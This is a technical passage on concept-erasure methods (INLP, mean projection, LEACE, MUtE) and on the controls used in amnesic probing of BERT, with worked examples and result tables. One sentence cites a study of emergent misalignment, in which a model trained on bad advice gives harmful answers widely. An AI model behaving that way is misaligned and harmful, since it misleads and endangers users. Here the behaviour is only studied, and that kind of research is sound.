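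But the eraser needs a word's class to choose a map. Saillenfest's theory assumes a perfect classifier. The practical version fits the maps with true labels, then uses a trained classifier to choose a map for each new representation, and that classifier makes mistakes. With the 95%-accurate probe from the toy case, about 5% of words would move the wrong way, and the class averages of x₁ would end up near 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0. An amnesic probing experiment has true labels for its test words and could use those instead.

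Real classes also differ in more than their means, so practical maps are more elaborate. MUtE repeatedly rotates the representations and then, separately for each class, reshapes each entry to follow a standard bell curve. The first reshaping step moves the middle of each class to zero, roughly as the toy maps do, and the later steps correct finer differences.

Saillenfest tested MUtE on several sets of text representations, including the BERT biographies, and found that a nonlinear probe's accuracy fell to about the majority baseline. The probe came from scikit-learn, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* considers that library's standard network too weak, so the erasure may be less complete than it appears. MUtE also reduced the accuracy of a profession classifier on the biographies from 80.0% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear erasers reduced it further, to 55.4% and 51.2%.

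To create counterfactuals, Saillenfest changed the gender in the representations of 628 short biographies and used a separate model to turn the results back into text. The gendered words in the output matched the intended gender 85% of the time, compared with 46% after shifting each representation by the difference between class means. The edits also changed other content, such as the location of one person's college, which went from Pennsylvania to South Carolina when "he" became "she". The model that generated the text may have caused some of these changes, although it produced much more faithful text from the representations of correctly rewritten biographies. MUtE handles one property at a time, and that property must have discrete values.

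## Damage from the erasure itself and the random-direction control

INLP removed 738 directions to hide dependency labels, though 40 would have been enough, so much of the resulting drop in word accuracy may come from deletion alone. To estimate how much, Elazar and colleagues repeated each experiment but removed the same number of random directions instead.

### Why removing any direction can hurt

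At BERT's last layer, where the word scores are Wh + b, the damage is easy to write down. If an eraser removes the component of h along a direction u of length 1, the score of word w, whose row of W is W_w, changes by

$$-(h \cdot u)(W_w \cdot u)$$

Removing a direction u leaves a word's score unchanged only if h or the word's row has no component along u, and a random direction almost never meets either condition exactly. For example, suppose h = (1.2, 1.0), the row for "is" is (1, 0), and the row for "are" is (0, 1). The model scores "is" higher, by 1.2 to 1.0. Removing the arbitrary direction (0.8, 0.6) changes h to about (−0.05, 0.06), and the model now scores "are" higher.

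In 768 dimensions, a random direction holds on average only 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so removing one does almost nothing. The damage builds up as more go. Suppose an experimenter removes r random directions out of d and m = d − r dimensions remain. The gap between two words' scores shrinks, on average, to m/d of its old size. That would be harmless if every gap shrank by exactly the same factor, but each gap also picks up a random error. Ignoring the constants, the ratio of the shrunken gap to the typical error is about

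$$\cos\theta \,\sqrt{\frac{d\,m}{r}}$$

where θ is the angle between h and the difference between the two words' rows. The table sets cos θ to 0.2 for illustration and adds the unmasked word accuracy that BERT actually reached after random removal. The accuracies for 264, 585 and 738 directions come from Elazar and colleagues, and the last two come from the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

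| Random directions removed | Dimensions left | Gap divided by typical error | Word accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | no error | 94.12 |
| 264 | 504 | 7.7 | 89.65 |
| 585 | 183 | 3.1 | 56.47 |
| 738 | 30 | 1.1 | 12.31 |
| 765 | 3 | 0.35 | 4.86 |
| 779 | 0 | 0 | 4.67 |

The formula is crude, since it considers one rival word and BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000, but it gets the overall pattern right. BERT's accuracy holds up quite well when it loses a third of its dimensions, then collapses as more are removed. The exact number therefore matters a lot when an experimenter removes a few hundred directions.

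The last row is a floor for accuracy. With no dimensions left, every word has the same representation, so BERT predicts the same word everywhere and is right only where that word occurs. Accuracy was the same 4.67% in every experiment, in both studies, that removed 768 or more random directions.

INLP can also do damage by setting each removed component to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about experiments that delete whole parts of a network, and lists alternatives, such as replacing a part's output with its average or with the constant that harms the model least. If BERT's vectors average 5 along some direction and rarely stray far from it, moving them all to 0 gives the next step inputs unlike those in training. LEACE avoids this because it removes only deviations from the average.

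### The control and its results

Elazar and colleagues concluded that the erased directions are important to how the model works only if erasing them did more damage than removing random directions. If random removal did similar or greater damage, they took the experiment as no evidence that the model uses the property.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied the same rule to INLP, mean projection and LEACE, comparing each eraser with removing the same number of random directions. Setting randomly chosen entries of the representation to zero gave the same results as removing random directions. Each cell in the table gives word accuracy first after erasing the property, then after removing the random directions instead. The intact model scores 94.12% unmasked and 56.98% masked.

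| Experiment | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, original, INLP | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| Unmasked, re-run, INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.6 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Unmasked, re-run, mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| Unmasked, re-run, LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |
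| Masked, original, INLP | 4.67 / 4.67 | 6.01 / 24.69 | 33.28 / 54.55 |
| Masked, re-run, INLP | 16.96 / 9.24 | 13.94 / 4.67 | 33.29 / 54.29 |
| Masked, re-run, mean projection | 44.61 / 56.70 | 34.20 / 56.69 | 48.56 / 56.87 |
| Masked, re-run, LEACE | 48.20 / 56.54 | 37.60 / 56.58 | 50.44 / 56.74 |

INLP passed the control for all three properties in the original unmasked experiments, but in the re-run it failed for dependency labels and fine part of speech because removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three properties in both settings. The KL divergences show the same pattern. In the unmasked re-run, erasing fine part of speech with INLP gave a divergence of 6.08, compared with 8.9 for removing random directions, while mean projection gave 1.63, compared with 0.02.

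Mean projection and LEACE, which erase more precisely than INLP, also change how much BERT seems to depend on each property. In the original unmasked experiment, INLP made dependency labels look most important, lowering accuracy by about 87 points, against about 82 for fine part of speech. With mean projection, the drops are about 15 points for dependency labels and 29 for fine part of speech, and with LEACE they are about 7 and 23. I trust this reversed order more, because INLP left accuracy so near the floor for both properties that they could hardly be told apart.

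### Counting the dimensions

In the unmasked experiments on fine part of speech, word accuracy after INLP was similar in the original (12.31%) and the re-run (14.6%), but accuracy after the random control fell from 56.47% to 4.86%. INLP ran for 13 rounds of 45 directions (one per class) in the original and 17 in the re-run, so the random control removed 585 directions in the original and 765 in the re-run, leaving 183 and 3 dimensions respectively. Where the two studies removed equal numbers of directions, as they did for coarse part of speech in the masked setting (240 each), their results agree to within 0.3 points.

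Removing 765 random directions leaves 3 dimensions, but removing INLP's 765 directions leaves more, so the comparison is unfair. The directions within a round of INLP can overlap, so a round can lower the rank by less than the number of classes. Elazar and colleagues assumed it always lowers the rank by exactly that number. A probe for 41 classes has 41 rows of weights, and if some rows are linear combinations of others, removing all 41 deletes fewer than 41 dimensions. Random directions practically never overlap in this way until they span the whole space.

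Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of the representations before and after erasure. Before erasure, it was 739 in the unmasked setting and 760 in the masked setting. They also measured the average cosine similarity between each representation and its altered version, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. In the table, the dimensions left by random removal are 768 minus the number of directions removed, and those left by INLP are the rank before erasure minus the measured reduction in rank.

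| Setting and property | Directions removed | Dimensions left, random | Dimensions left, INLP | Cosine, random | Cosine, INLP | Which hurt accuracy more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, dependency label | 779 | 0 | 110 | −0.04 | 0.31 | random |
| Unmasked, fine part of speech | 765 | 3 | 122 | 0.05 | 0.37 | random |
| Unmasked, coarse part of speech | 240 | 528 | 541 | 0.83 | 0.80 | INLP |
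| Masked, dependency label | 738 | 30 | 335 | 0.19 | 0.50 | random |
| Masked, fine part of speech | 900 | 0 | 320 | −0.03 | 0.47 | random |
| Masked, coarse part of speech | 240 | 528 | 550 | 0.83 | 0.75 | INLP |

INLP failed the control only in the four cases where random removal left at least 100 fewer dimensions than INLP did. The control removes the same number of directions as INLP but not the same rank, and here the difference is large enough to explain the failures. This explanation comes from arithmetic on the re-run's tables. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues instead attribute the failures to INLP's imprecision, and conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link between these properties and BERT's predictions.

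The measured cosines support the arithmetic. Removing random directions until m dimensions remain should leave a cosine of about √(m/768), which is 0.83 for 528 dimensions, 0.20 for 30 and 0.06 for 3. The measured values are 0.83, 0.19 and 0.05. An orthogonal projection can't produce a negative cosine, so the two slightly negative values are probably rounding error in vectors that were close to zero.

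The rank measurements are less exact. Mean projection for coarse part of speech appeared to raise the unmasked rank by 17, but a projection cannot raise rank. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed noise. The increase could also come from how NumPy, the library they used, computes rank. It counts the directions along which the data exceed a small threshold, which by default is proportional to the data's largest extent in any direction. Removing the direction of largest extent would lower the threshold, so more directions would count. An error of this size could matter for coarse part of speech, where the two ranks differ by only 13 or 22, but not for the other cases.

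The mismatch biases the control in one direction. Removing n directions can't lower the rank by more than n, so random removal always deletes at least as many dimensions as INLP. If INLP still does more damage, as it did for fine part of speech in the original experiment (12.31% against 56.47%), the number of deleted dimensions can't explain the difference. If INLP does less damage, the result is uninformative. The re-run's failures therefore don't show that INLP's directions are no better than random ones. They don't support INLP either, because these figures don't show how a control of equal rank would have turned out.

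The best-matched comparison in the re-run is coarse part of speech under INLP. In the unmasked setting, INLP and random removal left nearly the same number of dimensions and nearly the same cosine, but INLP lowered accuracy by 17 points more. The directions INLP removed clearly matter more to BERT than random ones. However, INLP deleted about 200 dimensions when 11 would have been enough, so those directions may matter for reasons other than part of speech.

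### When the control is too gentle

Mean projection and LEACE, by contrast, remove so few directions that the random control barely affects the model. Removing 41, 45 or 12 random directions left unmasked accuracy between 93.71% and 94.05%, compared with 94.12% for the intact model, so almost any visible damage would be enough for an eraser to pass the control.

The random control closely matches mean projection in the number of directions removed and in rank, but not in the size of the change. For an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that survives. In the unmasked setting, mean projection left average cosines of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.91 for the three properties, while the random controls left 0.97, 0.96 and 0.99. Mean projection therefore removed roughly 31% of the squared length for dependency labels and 17% for coarse part of speech, compared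 with about 5% and 2% for the controls. The directions that separate word classes hold much more of the representation than random ones do.

LEACE left cosines of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.89, against 0.97, 0.99 and 0.97 for random removal. The values for fine and coarse part of speech look swapped, because removing 45 random directions should give 0.97 and removing 12 should give 0.99. In the masked setting, LEACE left 0.89, 0.86 and 0.93, against 0.97, 0.97 and 0.99 for random removal.

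Mean projection and LEACE pass the control, which shows that the directions they remove matter more than an equal number of random directions, but not that they matter more than other directions that hold as much of the representation. The gap for fine part of speech (65.39% against 93.85%) is large enough that it would probably remain under a stricter control. The gap of about 4 points for coarse part of speech under LEACE is less certain to remain.

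The re-run also covers only one model, BERT, and only three properties, because the data for the other three were not available. Other models or properties could behave differently. The published figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from the repeated runs they tried.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found the same weakness when it applied amnesic probing to models for natural language inference. Removing small numbers of random directions consistently had no effect, so the control could not support the conclusions that Elazar and colleagues drew from it. The problem is worse in larger models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model with 5,120 numbers per representation that gives harmful answers on many topics after training on bad advice in one. Projecting out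 a small "persona" subspace throughout that training cut the rate of such answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. But a random subspace of rank 8 holds on average only 0.16% of a vector's squared length in that model, so the control was almost certain to show no effect.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed the direction found for a concept in each of 472 pairs of concepts and models, which reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average. This was 2,552 times the median reduction from random directions, but the ratio mostly reflects the number of dimensions in the models. As the paper points out, a random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 0.663 divided by 1/4,096 is about 2,700.

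A simple precaution is to check that the random-direction control changes the model's output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a language model, and the behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 cases in one set of 50 responses and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 cases, but it changed the text of 42 and 44 responses, so the control did have an effect. This check is easy to pass, though, because one different word early in a response can change everything after it.

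### Matching rank, variance and the size of the effect

The simplest improvement is to match the control's rank to the erasure's. For INLP, an experimenter would measure how many dimensions the erasure deleted and remove that many random directions. In the unmasked re-run, the control for fine part of speech would then remove about 617 directions instead of 765. Matching the rank rules out the explanation that deleting any set of that many dimensions would have done the same damage.

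Results at a single rank can still mislead, because the harm from random removal depends on the task. *Refit the Probe* compared INLP with random subspaces in small networks with 128-dimensional representations. It measured the relative drop, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the difference between the intact model's accuracy and chance. On the task of tracking whether a string of bits has contained an even or odd number of ones, removing about 96 random directions from a transformer caused a relative drop of 0.001, compared with 0.945 for INLP. On the task of tracking how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested, up to a depth of ten, removing 100 random directions caused a relative drop of 0.586, compared with 0.932 for INLP.

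A single bit can survive in very few dimensions, while a depth from 0 to 10 needs more. *Refit the Probe* therefore also compares all the networks after removing the same 32 directions. On the bracket task, the damage to the transformer was then only 0.038 for random removal but still 0.829 for INLP. Reporting the whole curve of damage against the number of directions removed is better still, because it doesn't depend on where the experimenter stops.

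Representations tend to vary a lot along directions that encode a property, so erasing those directions can remove much more variance than erasing random ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that, in each of five kinds of representation, a learned direction accounted for more of the total variance than any of 500 random directions. The learned direction's share ranged from 1.63% to 4.82%, while the random directions averaged at most 0.259%. A control that removes directions with equal variance rules out the explanation that losing that much variance would hurt the model whatever the directions encoded.

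*Refit the Probe* ran this control for single directions, using random ones whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of task and model, removing these random directions lowered performance by at most 0.004, so variance alone did not explain the damage from removing the probe's direction. The same check showed that a null result in one pretrained model was uninformative. The probe's direction for the even-or-odd task held no more variance than a random one, so removing it could not show whether the model used it.

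A harsher version of the control removes the directions of greatest variance, called the principal components. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, trained probes to find a subspace that represents position in a tree while language models worked out paths through small trees. In a model with 14 billion parameters, removing this six-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy about as much as removing the top six principal components of the model's general reasoning text. They take this as evidence that the subspace is causally important. However, they had restricted the probes to the ten directions of greatest variance, so the subspace was almost certain to have high variance. The damage may therefore have come from losing variance and not from losing the tree structure.

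An experiment on math word problems compared removing the probe's subspace with removing a random one of equal rank. Removing the probe's subspace lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's score by 33.77 points, while removing the random one lowered it by 6.23. For another model, the drops were 5.49 and 2.75 points, a gap small enough that a variance-matched control could plausibly remove it.

A control can also match how much the intervention disturbs the model's output overall. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) does this for steering, which adds a vector to the representations instead of removing a direction. Each random vector was scaled until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same KL divergence as the real one, between 0.09 and 0.11. Matching the vectors' lengths wouldn't be enough, since the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than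 others. Erasure has no scale to adjust, but an experimenter could get a similar match by removing random directions until the divergence on unrelated text equals the eraser's. A property passes this control if erasing it affects the task more than a general disturbance of the same size does.

A random-direction control can also be too disruptive when an experimenter adds directions instead of removing them. Removing a random direction takes away only the small part of the representation that lies along it, but adding a vector of fixed length along it can produce a representation that natural text never would. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises this concern about its own random control, which sometimes disrupted a model more than the intervention under test. The study instead draws its control directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary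 of directions the model tends to use. For each selected direction, it samples 20 others from the same dictionary and adds them at the same positions and with the same magnitude.

### How many random draws

A single random draw gives no idea of how much the control varies. With B draws, of which x do at least as much damage as the eraser, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is estimated as

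$$p = \frac{x + 1}{B + 1}$$

With one random draw, p can't go below 1/2. Luo and colleagues compared their steering vector with three families of random directions and required p to be below 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons. They used 320 draws per family, which allows a corrected p as low as 3/321, about 0.009. With 100 draws per family, the minimum would have been 3/101, about 0.03, and no vector could have passed.

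Many published controls use fewer random subspaces. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages over five, which makes the estimate more stable but shows little about the spread. Its projections keep each representation's average value, so the control doesn't move vectors to an arbitrary zero. For comparison, it also removes a subspace from a separately trained model that solves the same task. That subspace is as structured as the real one, so this tests whether any learned subspace for the task would do the same damage.

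Two draws of several hundred random directions in a 768-dimensional space will probably do very similar damage, so using a single draw is less of a problem for INLP. The draw matters more when the experimenter removes only a few directions, or samples only high-variance ones, because a few draws may then happen to remove something important.

### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

Another control is to shuffle the labels among the words, fit the same eraser to them, and measure the damage. Shuffling breaks the link between representations and labels but changes nothing else, so this control tests whether the fitting procedure picks out harmful directions whatever the labels are.

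Fitting the eraser to shuffled labels can be a stricter control than removing uniformly random directions. Suppose that one entry of a 768-number representation has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, all uncorrelated. The variance along a uniformly random direction averages about 1.1. If the experimenter splits the words at random into two classes, the difference between the class means leans towards the high-variance entry, and the variance along it averages about 11. Mean projection and LEACE fitted to shuffled labels therefore remove directions more like those they remove with the real labels. A least-squares probe, however, puts larger weights on entries that vary little, so a version of INLP built on such probes would remove directions with a variance of about 1. The control works as intended only if it uses the same eraser as the main experiment.

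Two studies from 2026 used this control on models of scientific data. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used LEACE to erase one measured quantity, then tested how well a probe could read a galaxy's redshift (how far its light has shifted towards red) later in the network. The probe's score fell by 0.054 after the real erasure. It fell by 0.011, about a fifth as much, after LEACE was fitted to shuffled labels, which removes a direction unrelated to the quantity. A new probe for the quantity scored 0.903 before any erasure, 0.902 after the control and about 0 after the real erasure, so the control had left the quantity intact. The study used only one shuffle, so it doesn't show how much the control's result varies between shuffles.

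*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested whether models of brain recordings use 63 features that clinicians have traditionally computed by hand. It ran three controls for each feature: a random subspace, the feature's values shuffled among the recordings, and a target made of random noise. But only the random subspace was used to decide whether a combination of feature, task and model passed. Erasing the feature had to do more damage than removing that subspace, by any margin, and the combination had to meet other conditions, including a test for statistical significance. Of 945 combinations, 648 passed, but that number depends partly on the choice to use the weakest control.

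Elazar and colleagues tried a control from earlier work on probing that gives every occurrence of a word the same arbitrary label. A probe can learn these labels by memorising each word's label, so INLP then erases the ability to tell words apart, which BERT needs to predict them. Erasing these labels did more damage than removing random directions but less than erasing the linguistic properties. Elazar and colleagues reasonably rejected this control, because even a large drop would be little evidence about part of speech. Shuffling labels across individual occurrences avoids the problem because the labels then carry no information about the word.

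Even properly shuffled labels can leave some of the real property in the control. Luo and colleagues built their real steering vector by averaging the differences between paired examples, such as a truthful and a flattering answer. For one control, they randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, flipping signs changes how far the average goes along that direction but not the direction itself. A quarter of the 320 control vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four with a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines above 0.8. The real vector's effect was 4.23, above the 95th percentile for each of the three families of control vectors, which was 2.35 for uniformly random directions, 3.84 for directions within the top eight principal components and 4.12 for the sign-flipped vectors.

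The overlap would be worse for erasure, because removing a direction and removing its opposite are the same operation. The sign-flipped vectors were about equally likely to point towards the real vector or away from it, so roughly half of them would have removed a direction whose cosine with the real one was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the control directions and the real one, which takes no further runs of the model. An eraser that fails against such a control may do so only because the control erased much of the same property.

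## Whether only the intended property was removed

Passing a fair random control shows that the erased directions matter to the model, but not which information in them matters. A probe uses whatever predicts its labels. English subjects usually come before objects, so erasing grammatical role can also remove information about word position. Erasing part of speech can likewise remove information about topic, because some kinds of text contain far more nouns than others.

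### Erasing a property the model never used

Suppose a representation has two entries. The first, x₁, is 1 for subjects and −1 for objects. The second, x₂, is 1 for words in the first half of the sentence and −1 for words in the second half. Subjects and objects are equally common, and 80% of them follow the usual order, with subjects early and objects late. The rest of the model ignores x₁ and gives one of two outputs probability σ(3x₂), which is about 95% for early words and 5% for late words.

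Setting x₁ to 0 isn't enough to erase grammatical role, because a linear probe could still guess the role from position, x₂, with 80% accuracy. Linear erasure requires subjects and objects to have the same average representation, and x₂ averages 0.6 for subjects and −0.6 for objects. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.6x₁ from x₂ and sets x₁ to 0. For an early subject, x₂ falls from 1 to 0.4, and the model's confidence falls from 95% to 77%. Amnesic probing would count this drop as evidence that the model uses grammatical role, even though the model doesn't use it.

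*LEACE* says that a model can be using a property only if its outputs contain information about it. The toy model meets this condition without using role, since its outputs reflect position and position predicts role.

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) construct a more extreme case. In their imaginary language, 30% of verbs are "walk", which is always plural, and the other 70% are "goes", which is always singular, so knowing the verb is enough to know its number. Deleting the dimension that encodes number would therefore leave all 0.88 bits of information about number in the rest of the representation. An eraser could remove that information only by deleting the verb's identity as well. Erasers aim to remove everything that predicts a property, but amnesic probing needs to remove only the property itself, and these goals conflict whenever properties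 correlate.

### Giving the true labels back

Elazar and colleagues tried to detect this problem with the restoration control, which they call the selectivity control. After erasing a property, they gave BERT the true label of each word and checked whether word accuracy recovered. If it did, they concluded that losing the property was enough to explain the drop. If it didn't, the eraser must have removed something else that BERT needed.

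Each label, such as "noun", gets its own vector of 32 numbers, which starts out random. The experimenter attaches that vector to the erased representation, so each word now has 800 numbers instead of 768. BERT's table of output weights has only 768 columns, so it needs 32 new ones, which also start out random. The scores become

$$W h^{\neg Z} + V e_z + b$$

where h^¬Z is the erased representation, e_z is the vector for the word's true label z, W is the original table of weights and V holds the new columns. Training then adjusts the label vectors and the enlarged output layer while the rest of BERT stays frozen.

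The table shows word accuracy after restoration in the original study and in the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. The intact model scores 94.12% unmasked and 56.98% masked.

| Experiment | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, original, INLP | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 |
| Unmasked, re-run, INLP | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Unmasked, re-run, mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
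| Unmasked, re-run, LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |
| Masked, original, INLP | 20.46 | 59.51 | 66.49 |
| Masked, re-run, INLP | 61.95 | 63.97 | 64.63 |
| Masked, re-run, mean projection | 64.72 | 66.95 | 65.09 |
| Masked, re-run, LEACE | 64.41 | 66.80 | 64.78 |

Elazar and colleagues took these results as support for INLP on every property except dependency labels and, to some extent, fine part of speech in the masked setting. For dependency labels, they suspected that removing so many directions had also removed unrelated features. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues concluded that mean projection and LEACE are more precise than INLP because accuracy recovered better after them. They also report gains of up to 96.61 points from restoring the labels, but these are inflated because the restoration code left out a component of the output step. As a result, accuracy before the labels were restored was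 between 0.1% and 6%, far below its level in the main experiments, so the restored accuracies are a better guide than the gains.

Many of the restored scores are higher than the intact model's, so the control does more than restore what was erased. When Elazar and colleagues added the labels to unedited representations and trained the model in the same way, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. Erasing information about where phrases start did no damage, but the control still raised unmasked accuracy from 94.00% to 96.96%.

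A fair target for a restored model in the unmasked setting is therefore about 97% to 98%, not 94.12%. Against that target, mean projection and LEACE still recover nearly everything, and so does INLP for coarse part of speech. INLP falls about 5 points short for fine part of speech and 10 to 24 points for dependency labels.

The labels help even more in the masked setting, where BERT has to predict a hidden word. They were assigned with the word visible, so they supply its part of speech, which BERT may have got wrong. A linear probe recovered the coarse part of speech of a masked word only 84.40% of the time. This extra information explains how accuracy after restoration could reach 66.49%, almost 10 points above the intact model.

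The original masked experiment on dependency labels happens to isolate the effect of the labels. INLP had left nothing in the representations, so word accuracy was at its floor of 4.67%. Restoring the labels raised it to 20.46%, and all of that gain came from guessing a likely word given its true dependency label.

Restoration also can't show which of two linear erasers is gentler if both delete the same directions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a linear classifier refitted on either eraser's output makes the same predictions, provided its loss has a unique minimum and training doesn't penalise large weights. This is because the two outputs differ only by a reversible linear map, which the new weights can compensate for.

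Mean projection and LEACE both delete the directions that separate the class means, so the theorem predicts nearly equal accuracies after retraining. In the re-run, these accuracies differ by at most 0.17 points in the unmasked setting. Before retraining, mean projection lowered accuracy for dependency labels by about 7 points more than LEACE did. Retraining hides this difference, which matters when the rest of the model is frozen.

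The most serious weakness of the restoration control is that it can succeed when the model never used the property. In the toy case, LEACE turned x₂ into x₂ − 0.6x₁. The control gives the retrained output layer the true role, which is the same as x₁, so the layer can add 0.6x₁ back and recover x₂ exactly. The damage came from losing position, and the role labels only let the layer rebuild it, but the full return of performance would be read as evidence that losing role caused the damage.

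Restoration is therefore a good test for collateral damage when the labels can't help rebuild the lost information. It detected such damage when INLP removed dependency labels. But it is a poor test for the removal of correlated properties, which it was also meant to detect.

Two changes would make the control easier to interpret. An experimenter could replace the true label with the one a probe predicts from the intact representation, so that the model receives no information it didn't already have. The experimenter could also retrain the output layer on the erased representations without supplying any property labels, to measure how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone.

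### Why a probe picks up other properties

It seems natural to hope that a probe will ignore correlated properties when the property itself is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even under conditions that favour the probe. They consider a main task, such as predicting a person's profession from a text, and a concept to erase, such as gender. Their main assumptions are:

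- The representation is frozen and neatly divided, with some entries depending only on the concept and the others only on the main task.
- The concept entries alone are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept with 100% accuracy.
- Among the examples that are hardest for a probe using only the concept entries, the task entries also predict the concept.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest example.

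Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the task entries, although this doesn't improve its accuracy. The margin depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards the task entries moves those examples further from the boundary, and the other examples are far enough away that the tilt still widens the margin.

A small example shows how large the tilt can be. Each person is a point (g, p), where the sign of g gives the gender and the sign of p gives the profession. One gender has people at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the other has their mirror images at (−1, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only g and a probe that weights g and p equally both classify everyone's gender correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.41, so training favors the second.

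INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). The person at (3, 1) moves to (1, −1), which reverses the sign of p, so a frozen profession classifier that uses only p now gets this person wrong. It can only guess for the person at (1, 1), who moves to (0, 0), and is still right about the person at (3, −1), who moves to (2, −2). The same happens to their mirror images. Erasing gender has cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to chance, even though it never used gender.

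Kumar and colleagues prove that further rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing. Each round also shrinks the representations if its probe uses a direction along which they still vary, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

They tested the argument on real and artificial data without relying on the assumptions. They first trained classifiers that should not use the concept, by using training data in which the concept had only one value. They then froze these classifiers and ran INLP to remove the concept, using datasets in which the task and concept labels agreed to different degrees. Successful erasure should not change such a classifier's predictions.

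In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Accuracy eventually fell to chance unless the task label and the concept were uncorrelated. For two tasks on tweets, with the tweet's author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. On artificial text, it fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger.

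Because the text was artificial, Kumar and colleagues could also test directly whether a classifier used the concept, sentence length. They changed the length of the sentences and measured how much the classifier's predictions moved. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, the predictions moved by about 25 percentage points after around seven rounds of INLP, just as accuracy began to drop. They had moved less before INLP, so erasure had made the classifier depend more on the property it was meant to remove.

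Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly report that such classifiers use the concept. Their experiments show that a drop in accuracy after INLP is not enough to establish that a classifier uses a concept, but the test they describe is only the first part of amnesic probing, without its controls. A random-direction control would probably not have helped, since INLP's directions overlapped with the task's and most random directions would not. Restoration might not have helped either, because concept labels that correlate with the task also provide some information about it. However, INLP does not always damage the main task. Erasing phrase boundaries, for example, did not reduce unmasked BERT's accuracy.

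Canby and colleagues object that earlier studies showed such failures only when someone could fine-tune the model after erasure, which is not the case in causal probing. That objection doesn't apply to the experiments above, which kept the main classifier frozen. They also object, fairly, that the earlier work covered only linear erasure and not methods that change a property's value.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that any method built on a probe would fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, and they avoid the problem with margins because every example counts towards a class mean. In the example with gender and profession, the class means differ along the direction (7, 1), which is close to the gender axis. Mean projection removes that direction and leaves the sign of p correct for all six people. But class means still reflect correlations, as the toy case with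 subjects and objects showed, so these methods reduce the damage but don't remove its cause.

### Protecting a correlated property

An experimenter who knows which correlated property is at risk can use an eraser that protects it. Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, which, like the SPLINCE variant of LEACE, erases one property while keeping the representation's covariance with another property's labels. It makes the smallest edit that achieves both. They argue that for a frozen model this could be more precise than LEACE, for example by removing gender bias while leaving grammatical gender intact.

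In the toy case, the experimenter would use SPLICE to protect position. For an early subject, x₂ becomes 0.625, compared with 0.4 under LEACE, and the model's confidence falls to 87% instead of 77%. For an early object, which is much rarer, x₂ becomes 2.5. Together, these changes keep the covariance between x₂ and position at 1, whereas LEACE cuts it to 0.64. The model's output still changes because SPLICE preserves the covariance but not the individual values of x₂. SPLICE also needs labels for the property it protects, so it can't protect a correlated property that nobody has thought of.

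Protecting a correlated property can also leave the erased one easy to recover. After SPLICE, early subjects have x₂ = 0.625 and early objects have x₂ = 2.5, so x₂ perfectly identifies the role of any word known to be early. LEACE has the same problem, with values of 0.4 and 1.6. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for this by training a separate probe for the concept within each class of the main task. It finds that a concept linear probes can hardly detect across the whole dataset may still be readable within individual classes.

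Guerner and colleagues change the measurement instead of the eraser. They split each representation into a part that encodes the concept and a remainder, then pair the concept part of one text with the remainder of another, as if the two were independent:

$$q(h) = p(h_{\parallel})\, p(h_{\perp})$$

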